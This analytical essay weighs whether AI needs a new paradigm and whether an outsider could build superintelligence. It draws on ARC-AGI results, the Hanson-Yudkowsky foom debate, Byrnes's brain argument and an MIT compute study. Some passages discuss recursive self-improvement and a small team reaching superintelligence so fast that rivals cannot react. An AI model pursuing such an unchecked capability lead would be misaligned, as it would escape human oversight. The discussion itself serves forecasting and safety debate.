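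Neurosymbolic researchers want to combine neural networks with the explicit rules and concepts of symbolic AI. Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, told the publication Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net: adding data and parameters makes the mesh finer, but some holes always remain. He argues that people can invent new concepts, such as number or entropy, because they keep revising the web of concepts in their heads. A trained language model can recombine what it has stored, but its parameters are fixed. Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, therefore adds a symbolic procedure to a language model, aiming to generate scientific hypotheses.

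His main demonstration is weak evidence for the approach. The company says an engineer asked its system for a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet, and got a successful design based on butterfly wing scales. Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got a result they thought looked similar. Scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades. To support Cao's claim, a system would have to produce an idea that a language model could not have assembled from its training data, which is very hard to establish.

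### The hardware lottery

A field might miss a good idea even when nobody is prejudiced against it. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, who formerly led research at the AI company Cohere, argues that some ideas win because they suit the available computers and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. One of her examples is the neural network, which ran poorly on ordinary processors. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, researchers did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

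Hooker worries that the hardware lottery is now harder to escape. Chip companies design their products for the calculations that today's neural networks need, so an idea that requires a different kind of calculation runs slowly and looks worse than it is. A better idea could go unnoticed for this reason, but running slowly is not evidence that an idea is better, since a bad idea that requires different calculations would also run slowly.

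In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Recent small models often beat much larger older ones, which suggests to her that developers should look beyond compute for progress. The comparison shows that methods and data matter a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that scale has stopped helping, because a large laboratory can apply the same improvements to a large model and usually does.

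### What the new companies have raised and shown

Hooker has since co-founded Adaption Labs, one of many companies that pursue alternatives or additions to the usual approach. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is another. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls these companies "neolabs" and notes that veterans of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started many of them. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, founded Core Automation because, like Silver, he thinks models must be able to learn continuously.

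LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and now has his own company, AMI Labs, which raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, runs World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional space and released *Atlas* in September 2026.

| Company | Approach | Reported funding and valuation | Results made public | Source |
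|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | World models based on JEPA | $1.03 billion, at $3.5 billion before the new money | Research papers by LeCun and colleagues | Financial Express |
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | Reinforcement learning without human data | $1.1 billion, at $5 billion | No product | Kahn; Transformer |
| World Labs (Li) | Models of three-dimensional space | $1 billion, at about $5 billion | Atlas, which generates video and reconstructs scenes from photographs | Transformer; World Labs |
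| Odyssey | World models | $310 million, at $1.45 billion | Early models; its chief executive compares the field's current systems to GPT-2 | Transformer |
| Unreasonable Labs (Cao) | Language models with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million | The butterfly-wing design | Transformer |

Investors in AMI Labs paid mainly for people and plans, so the funding is poor evidence in the company's favour. When AMI announced it, the company had neither a product nor a research result of its own, as LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* observes. Three months earlier, LeCun and several future colleagues had published VL-JEPA, a model that answers questions about images. It roughly matched slightly larger models, which LeMagIT considers unremarkable in itself, but it reportedly needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. AMI's chief executive has said that the company starts from fundamental research and will not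 follow the usual timetable for products and revenue, so a lack of results after less than a year is equally poor evidence against it.

World Labs has the most results so far. Its model, Atlas, can produce up to a minute of high-resolution video in which the scene stays consistent as the camera moves. The company also says that Atlas is a transformer and improves with more training compute, so this supposed alternative to scaling also benefits from more chips.

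None of these projects is the work of one person. Silver has hired six senior colleagues, four of them from DeepMind. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Silver's company will use Google's cloud and NVIDIA's newest chips. A team of about thirty at Meta carried out the robot experiments with V-JEPA 2. If any of these well-funded projects succeeded, it would be evidence against the present methods, but it wouldn't show that one person could have replaced them. Fortune (2026) traces many of today's efforts to a 2018 paper on world models by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, which is the closest thing to a small-group origin.

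### How the ARC-AGI tests fared

People who think the present approach is missing something have tried to design tests that reveal it. The best known come from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that continues the work of the AI researcher François Chollet. In ARC-AGI-2, which it released in March 2025, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For each puzzle, at least two people had found the answer within two attempts. Language models without extra reasoning scored 0% and reasoning models only a few per cent, which seemed to support the critics. Eleven months later Google announced a score of 84.6%, verified by ARC Prize, for its Gemini 3 Deep Think system.

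ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a human player. People can solve all the games. When the benchmark was released, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

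OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that it scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that presents the game to the model and passes back its actions. The Standard harness is the same for every developer, and ARC Prize uses it to compare models. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context, which control what information from earlier in the game stays available to the model.

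Astra's lower score is the right one to compare with Opus 5's, and it is still twice as high. The higher score helps show whether present kinds of systems can do the task at all, since people also rely on memory and notes. Silver and Sutton can point out that 37 points came from managing memory outside the network's parameters, while they think a real learner would store its lessons in the parameters. But those points came from ordinary software engineering and required no new way of learning.

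The tests had looked like strong evidence that current methods lacked something basic, but most of that evidence is gone. The remaining evidence is narrower. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and its games do not involve physical objects or months of continuous learning. High scores also don't show how a laboratory achieved them. If Google or OpenAI used an important new idea and kept it private, the scores would be evidence both that new ideas matter and that large organisations can find them.

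One detailed forecast has had more mixed results. In early 2025 Thane Ruthenis argued in *A Bear Case*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that no known method would lead to human-level AI. He wrote that game-playing agents got stuck in loops, but Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this is no longer a general weakness. He also doubted that longer reasoning would solve mathematics, and added that if it did, his other predictions might fail too. But he mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, because he thought it was not that difficult. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026, which therefore does not count against him. His prediction that known methods will stay weak where answers are hard to check is still open.

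### How soon a new paradigm might arrive

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at about 50%, Transformer reports. His estimate shows that outsiders aren't the only people who think new ideas may be needed. It also leaves an even chance that known techniques, with some further innovation, will be enough.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that even if language models are a dead end, human-level AI may not be far off, because the delay depends on how fundamental a change is needed. LeCun would keep deep learning and replace the language model, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017. He then estimates the wait for an advance of similar importance using Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that things tend to last about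 as long again as they have already lasted.

He gives the results without the formula, but it is simple to derive. Suppose a paradigm is a years old and will last L years in total before a successor appears. If the present is a random moment in its life, the fraction that has already passed, a/L, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A successor appears within the next t years if L is no more than a + t, which is the same as saying that a/L is at least a/(a + t). The probability is therefore

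P(t) = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

For the transformer, a is 9, so the chance of a successor within three years is 3/12, or 25%. It reaches 50% after nine years. For deep learning, a is 16, and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander therefore concludes that even people who want a new paradigm should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. The formula also has a long tail, which he mentions only in passing. For the transformer, it gives a 10% chance that no successor appears for another 81 years.

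The calculation assumes that the present is a random moment in the paradigm's life. That fits badly with a list of paradigms drawn up in hindsight, because an idea gets on the list only after people have recognised its importance, which can take years. In 2019 a similar list would probably have ended with deep learning, then nine years old, and the formula would have given a 25% chance of a successor within three years, even though the transformer had already existed for two. If JEPA eventually succeeds, historians will date the new paradigm to 2022, which would mean that the successor Alexander is waiting for is already four years old.

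The answer also depends on which paradigm Alexander starts from. The 25% point is only eight months away if he starts from reasoning models, which his own list dates to 2024, but almost twenty years away if he starts from multi-layer networks, which he dates to 1967. He picks the transformer because sceptics such as LeCun say the field went wrong there. That is a sensible way to answer them, but it is no reason to think the next idea will take a similar time. Human-level AI might also need two such ideas, or an idea other than the next one to arrive.

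Alexander thinks the formula probably overstates the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI systems may soon add to it. This separate argument is plausible, but he doesn't quantify it. His calculation is enough to refute the claim that needing a new paradigm must mean waiting decades, though the 25% figure itself deserves little confidence.

He also makes a prediction that does not depend on the formula. While language models keep improving with scale, large laboratories have little reason to risk a different approach. If the improvement stops, he expects progress to resume after a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have. On his own list, however, modern deep learning came 43 years after multi-layer networks. Researchers had the idea throughout that time but lacked the data and suitable chips. Hooker's argument implies that there could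 be another long delay if the right proposal runs badly on the millions of chips the laboratories have bought. JEPA would probably avoid this delay, since Meta's version already uses transformers, but Sutton's 20-watt learner might need machines that nobody has built.

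## The case that one person or a small group could still do it

AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have each raised over a billion dollars to pursue an unorthodox idea. But Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, expects a small group with few resources to develop superintelligence (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025). Superintelligence here means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card could provide enough compute to train a human-level system from scratch.

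Byrnes fears this outcome and hopes the researchers working towards it fail. He estimates that over 95% of people in AI safety and governance expect language models to get there instead. But the idea that a small team could do it predates language models, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson worked out most of the arguments years earlier.

### A few deep insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. They were already arguing about this on a mailing list in 1998. Hanson wrote that if most AI progress came from half a dozen big insights, they would fit on a short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Because this was plainly false, he inferred that progress depends on many little insights that take years to accumulate. In *Re: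 Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that two sentences can express the core of general relativity but take years to understand. That is a fair answer to Hanson's test, though it also means a lone researcher with a short idea may need a long education first.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued again in 2008 on Hanson's blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" means an AI improves its own abilities very quickly. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries.

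Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. He understood what computers would become long before most people did, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

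Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far one competitor gets ahead of the others. Leads tend to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, which he calls lumpy design, and when earlier wins make later ones easier. They tend to be smaller when competitors share standards and can learn about each other's work. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own work. He thinks recursivity explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

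In his 1998 message, Yudkowsky had written the idea as an equation,

y′ = P(y)

where y is an AI's ability and P(y) is the speed at which an AI of that ability improves itself. The effect on a lead depends on P. If P is proportional to y, a team that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. If P is proportional to y², the leader's ability reaches infinity in a finite time, at which point the follower has improved only elevenfold. No real system could do this, and Yudkowsky said he would bet all his possessions that an AI would not follow his simple equation. But the comparison shows how much a small team needs from recursivity: its returns have to grow faster than its ability. Hanson saw no reason why AI should have more of this advantage than a team of human toolmakers.

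Hanson (2011) debated Yudkowsky at a private event that year and wrote afterwards, in *Debating Yudkowsky*, that the key issue was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. If they are chunky enough, a team could build one into an AI, which would find the next one faster than all other teams combined. Within weeks, such an AI might know more than the rest of the world. Hanson listed six reasons Yudkowsky had given for expecting insights of this size and answered each.

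| Yudkowsky's reason, as Hanson reports it | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others | Brain chemistry or the way people choose partners could explain this without a difference in brain design |
| People make many specific errors in reasoning | Every mind has to trade accuracy for speed and cost |
| Humans completely dominate chimpanzees | Language and free hands let humans accumulate insights through culture |
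| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists | Many people cannot either, and nothing suggests that their brains have a different design |
| The invention of science brought progress in many fields | Science needed enough people and communication, but no change to the brain |
| Researchers who aim for general AI focus on its overall design | They are a small minority, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

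Hanson's own case began with research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Innovations useful across many areas are rarer, and thinking covers every mental task. He expected powerful AI to get its abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing resources, and only a little from new designs.

Language models support part of each view. Their abilities do depend on enormous amounts of text and compute, as Hanson expected. But he had also cited Cyc, a project to give a computer common-sense knowledge piece by piece, whereas language models acquire their knowledge through a fairly simple learning method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traces most of the gain in training efficiency to just two changes, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. But a team with a big insight may not stay far ahead. Google did not dominate the field after inventing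 the transformer, because it published the design and its rivals used it.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that DeepMind's new Go program supported his side of the debate. AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design than earlier versions, with one neural network instead of two, and it became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. Hanson replied in 2018 that one big advance should not change anyone's view of AI progress much, just as one big earthquake should not much change anyone's view of earthquakes in general. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. DeepMind belonged to Google, so the example is much better evidence that big insights matter than that small groups can produce them.

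Hanson also proposed a test. If one divides each paper's citation count by the average for its field and year, the results follow the same curve in most disciplines. He reasoned that a field with unusually large advances should have unusually concentrated citations, and predicted that machine learning's citations would not be unusually concentrated. He later noticed that the test might not work, because citations might depend only on how a paper ranks within its field. The curve would then look the same however large the best advances were.

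### The argument from the brain

Byrnes bases his case for a big missing insight on the human brain:

1. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, contains about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers. Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning method that starts from random settings.
2. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which is fairly small. One person who commented on his essay puts the relevant part at about a megabyte.
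3. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees.
4. The same brain design has enabled people to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, although none of these had much to do with life on the African savannah.
5. A compact learning method can therefore do all of this, and nobody knows how it works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories, and simulations based on them have no practical use today.

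Byrnes concludes that machine learning is still missing important insights. He thinks language models lack the "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that developers make up for this with huge amounts of compute and labour.

A common objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable idea already. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts had verified only around five cases in which a technology jumped ahead by more than ten years' worth of progress at its earlier rate. Byrnes replies to the objection that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. A million-dollar prize has not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, yet the eventual proof might turn out to be short.

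The brain shows that a compact design can produce human intelligence, but it is weaker evidence of how hard that design is to discover. Byrnes himself notes that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying. Another commenter points out that a genome has plenty of room for 20 separate innovations. Evolution works in small steps, so each innovation was probably useful by itself. A team that found a few of them might get a mediocre system and still have years of work ahead. A third commenter disagrees, arguing that an engineer who copies a modern steam engine part by part may have nothing that works until the last part is in place.

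Current methods may also already have everything essential. One critic of the essay quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The critic adds that several newer network designs match the transformer but do not clearly beat it, which suggests most improvement comes from scale.

Hanson argues that people outdid chimpanzees mainly because they could pass on knowledge. If he is right, a copy of the brain's learning method would still need a great deal of knowledge to be useful. Byrnes has a good partial answer. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained on no grammatical text would not. This shows that the brain does more than absorb what other people already know, but not that it could produce modern science without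 centuries of accumulated knowledge.

### What training and development would cost

Byrnes expects the new method to need a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new system would take about 2 × 10^22. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100 chips. Ten of them would finish in a little over three weeks if each ran at its theoretical peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second.

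A commenter estimates that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime, and that this much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025. At that price, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000, which many individuals could afford. However, his thousandfold saving is a guess based on his views about which calculations the brain performs, and nobody can check those views properly until someone understands how the brain works.

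He also expects that once the new method does anything that looks like a step towards human-level AI, it will reach superintelligence after only 0 to 30 person-years of further work. He contrasts this with AI 2027, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence after millions of person-years. His estimate excludes the work before that first impressive result, which could still take very long and might involve many people.

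Byrnes explains the difference with a formula from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People who expect language models to reach superintelligence quickly think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that optimisation power will rise even faster. Byrnes expects a new method with low recalcitrance. If recalcitrance were a thousand times lower, ten people could make progress as quickly as 10,000 could otherwise.

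Bostrom thought the size of the successful project would depend on the kind of AI. A system with many parts that need careful adjustment would probably require a large project, but a small team or even an individual might build one that depends on a few basic principles. He considered a small project more likely to make the final breakthrough if most earlier work was public. The large laboratories have become more secretive since then, which makes that less likely. Byrnes is less concerned about the secrecy because he thinks the important work consists of small experiments that researchers publish openly.

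Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disagrees with Byrnes about how much compute will be needed. He argues in a comment on the essay that developers will have weaker, less efficient versions of the new method before they have the complete one. A large laboratory could make a weak version useful by giving it far more compute or combining it with language models. Greenblatt expects that someone with a much bigger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and that this will happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

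He also doubts that a simple core leads to quick development. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but developers needed many years to reach today's systems. Even in Go, he estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times more compute.

Byrnes replies that language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did in board games, so it would do little of interest until it was almost complete. By then, surpassing human ability would be comparatively easy. He doubts that adding imitation would help. If Alice doesn't understand Bob, she can ask what he means, and a habit of repeating him would probably make her learn less.

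Greenblatt answers that people do learn from imitation, and that engineers could find better ways to combine human data with the new method. He has the stronger case here, because a developer would have good reason to try the combination and would need only one version to work. AlphaZero also fits Byrnes's argument poorly, because DeepMind built it using far more compute than an individual could readily afford.

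Byrnes then asks what could slow the new method once it starts to look promising. Greenblatt answers that inefficiency could, because if the first useful version needs a thousand times as much compute as a human brain, researchers will take time to close the gap.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tries to show that such gaps close quickly. He argues that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning methods have improved the training efficiency of language models less than tenfold since 2018. Much of the remaining improvement came from data and from tuning software to particular chips. Tuning has a limit because no chip can exceed full capacity.

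Byrnes checks this account against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning methods for 5 and tuning for 2.5. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his account was plausible and did not measure them separately.

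Byrnes says he has never trained a language model and does not consider the comparison strong evidence. But if he is right, a new method might not need thousands of person-years of small improvements. A large laboratory could still make an early version work by using more compute, so his argument answers only part of Greenblatt's objection.

### A chain of conditions

For an outsider to build the leading system, four things have to be true:

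1. A decisive idea is missing.
2. An outsider finds it before the large laboratories do.
3. The idea proves its worth on a small budget.
4. The outsider can use it before a large laboratory copies it.

The chance that all four conditions hold is the product of their probabilities, provided each is estimated given that the earlier conditions hold. The values below are hypothetical and only illustrate the calculation.

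| Condition | All conditions at 0.3 | Last two at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive idea is missing | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| An outsider finds it first | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| It proves its worth on a small budget | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| The outsider uses it before a laboratory copies it | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| **All four conditions** | **0.8%** | **5.8%** |
| **First three conditions only** | **2.7%** | **7.2%** |

Byrnes's arguments about cheap training and fast development mostly concern the last two conditions. Someone who fully accepted them could set both values to 1, but would still get only 9% without changing the first two.

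Members of an online forum argued about the second condition while discussing a story about someone building human-level AI on a laptop. One thought a lucky graduate student in Wellington might plausibly supply the last missing insight. Another put the chance of an independent person doing so below 5%, even if only one insight remained to be found. Large laboratories pay many people to look for it, and they might work out the remaining details in a couple of weeks. If there were a 30% chance that only one insight was missing, the overall chance would be below 1.5%.

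The first person agreed that few independent people work on the problem, but said that many students and small university groups submit papers to machine-learning conferences. The sceptic answered that some papers are over a hundred times more useful than others, and that all the impressive systems had come from big laboratories. A third participant objected that, by this reasoning, Google would never have overtaken Yahoo in search, and Lockheed Martin would have beaten SpaceX to a commercially successful reusable rocket. The sceptic replied that almost any good idea can make a start-up succeed, while human-level AI needs a much more specific one.

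Google is a better example than SpaceX of what one or two people can do, because two graduate students developed its original search method, while SpaceX needed engineers, factories and a lot of money. Even if any particular outsider is very unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one will can be much higher. Suppose 10,000 people each had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of finding an important new idea. Each would almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 9.5%.

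The conditions are probably correlated, because a simple idea that needs little compute would be easier for an outsider to find, test and use. Suppose a decisive idea is missing, and there is a one in four chance that it is of this kind. Suppose also that each of the last three conditions has a probability of 0.9 if it is, and 0.1 if it is not. The average for each condition is still 0.3, as in the first column of the table, but the chance that all three hold is 18.3% instead of 2.7%. With the first condition included, the total rises from 0.8% to 5.5%. Multiplying the averages would therefore make a breakthrough by an outsider look much less likely than it is.

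The correlation can also work against the outsider. If one person can test an idea with few resources, so can a large laboratory, and the laboratory will know what to copy once it sees a convincing demonstration. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups and individuals could train a superintelligence once the method was known, so the outsider would need to keep the method secret or move extremely fast. Byrnes thinks the step from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence might take between almost no time and two years. If a single training run reached superintelligence, rivals could have no time to react. Two years would probably be enough for them to catch up, since other developers needed only months to produce their own versions of AlphaFold 2 and o1.

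Without the fourth condition, the claim is only that an outsider finds the decisive idea and shows that it works, whoever builds the leading system. This weaker claim is at least as likely as the full one, and could be much more likely if laboratories copy quickly. Its probability is 7.2% with the values in the second column. If the outsider had only a 10% chance of using the idea before a laboratory copied it, the probability that an outsider had the idea and a large laboratory built the system would be 6.5%.

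Hanson's view of AI leaves room for one person or a small group to make an important advance. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) discusses Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI will consist of many specialised services, often from different companies. If so, an outsider with a better learning method could sell it as one part of a larger system. Drexler's critics expect a unified system to work better. If they are right, the outsider might have to sell the whole company, as AlexNet's developers did to Google.

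## How much of a lead is compute and how much is private know-how

An outsider with a better method could beat the large laboratories only if the method were worth more than their advantage in compute, and only until they copied it. Existing models give some idea of how much private methods have been worth and how long they have stayed private.

### A study of 809 models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, MIT researchers Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson try to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They estimated each model's training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, because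 training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

- y is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones.
- c is training compute, and β is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute. β₀ is a constant.
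- δ is shared progress. It has the same value for every model released in the same period, and the researchers use three periods of nine months to a year.
- ν is the developer's own efficiency, which the researchers call "secret sauce". Each of ten large developers has its own value, measured against small developers.
- ε is whatever remains, such as a model's specialisation, luck in training, or something the company learned partway through the study.

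β came out at 0.79, so ten times the compute would lift a model from 30% to about 49%. Dividing one of the other terms by β converts it into compute. Shared progress between the first and last periods was 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. A developer in the first period would therefore have needed 7.5 times the compute to match a similar model from the last.

| Comparison | Difference in compute or equivalent |
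|---|---|
| Shared progress, first period to last | 7.5 times |
| DeepSeek against small developers | 2.3 times |
| Most efficient large developer against small developers | 61 times |
| Two models from one developer (90th against 10th percentile of efficiency) | 41 times |
| Compute of the leading model, first period to last | about 5,000 times |

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in performance and the developer explains 14%. Nearly half remains unexplained. Compute matters much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the leading model in their first period, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the leading model in their last. They summarise these shares as 80 to 90%.

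The effect of private methods appears mainly in small models. Among large developers, the compute needed to score 15% on the exam fell fiftyfold, with shared progress and developers' own methods contributing about equally. But the researchers count "teacher models" among a developer's private methods. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the researchers' formula counts only the small model's compute, so some of the apparent 61-fold efficiency may come from compute used earlier on the large model.

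### How well the result holds up

Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 in log-odds. According to the equation, extra compute should have added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3. The actual rise was about 1.3 smaller than this total because GPT-4.5 did worse than predicted and Llama 2 did better. An overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute would produce this pattern.

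OpenAI does not publish GPT-4.5's training compute, so the researchers used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they warned were very uncertain. Alan D. Thompson, who runs the site, starts from an estimated number of parameters and a typical ratio of tokens to parameters. His figure for GPT-4.5 is 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's is 6.4 × 10^25, about 60 times lower, though it rates its own figure as low-precision. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26. If the study's figure is right, GPT-4.5, which came out at about the same time, used nearly nine times as much compute as Grok 3.

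Two other clues suggest a number in between. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip ran at 30% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, training would have taken between 9 × 10^25 and 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying the team was "aiming for another 10x jump". Ten times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

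The next table keeps the study's β and changes only GPT-4.5's compute.

| Basis for GPT-4.5's compute | FLOP | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Share of the rise in log-odds due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study | 4 × 10^27 | 5,000 times | 115% |
| Chips and days, high estimate | 4.3 × 10^26 | 540 times | 85% |
| Ten times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 260 times | 75% |
| Chips and days, low estimate | 9.3 × 10^25 | 120 times | 64% |
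| Epoch AI's listed figure | 6.4 × 10^25 | 80 times | 59% |

Compute is still the largest factor in every row, but it no longer explains the entire rise. For the larger half of the models from major developers, β is 0.47, which would lower compute's share further, to 68% in the first row and 35% in the last. That β may be too low, because errors in the compute estimates would make it look smaller.

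The starting point is also doubtful. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, in the study's first period, and Epoch AI estimates that it used 26 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Part of the 5,000-fold growth therefore reflects the gap between Meta and OpenAI in 2023. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compute grew between threefold and twentyfold. With the study's β, that growth adds 0.4 to 1.0 in log-odds, compared with 0.7 from shared progress. On these numbers, published or widely known methods contributed about as much to the frontier over those two years as extra compute did.

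Mertens and colleagues checked their result by leaving out all the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then became the last leader, with 73.2%, and compute still explained about four-fifths of the rise. However, V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token, and the study counted all of them. If only the 37 billion are counted, V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, one-eighteenth of what the study assumed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives an independent estimate of 2.9 × 10^24. V3 would then have used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and compute would explain roughly a quarter of the rise. DeepSeek's 2.3-fold efficiency in the earlier table is probably too low for the same reason.

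The same problem seems to arise with GPT-4. Thompson's page *GPT 4* lists it as a mixture of experts with 1.76 trillion parameters, trained on 16 trillion tokens. With these figures, the study's formula would give 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate.

Relying on one exam is a less serious problem than these errors. The researchers repeated the analysis on a set of difficult mathematics problems and attributed 73% of the last leader's performance to compute. On those problems, shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, compared with 7.5-fold on the exam.

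The study's end date matters more. The study leaves out reasoning models because the researchers had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When the researchers added ten reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale was still the main factor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. GPT-5 probably did not cost less to develop overall, since OpenAI's spending on research and training compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

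The study also provides little evidence about how good OpenAI's private methods are. Its central estimate is that OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as a small developer, but the 95% range runs from one-fifth as efficient to more than 500 times as efficient. The range is this wide because the data include few OpenAI models and the compute figures for those models are uncertain.

### How quickly rivals copy

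The academics who built RoseTTAFold knew only that AlphaFold 2 compared the sequences of related proteins using attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer, and that it predicted the finished structure directly. DeepMind did not publish the model's exact design, the error it minimised or the training techniques until 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared.

The team trained its model on 64 graphics processors for four weeks. Epoch AI estimates that this was about half the compute AlphaFold 2 needed, so copying did not take a large organisation. The copy still scored ten points lower, which suggests that the unpublished details contributed to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

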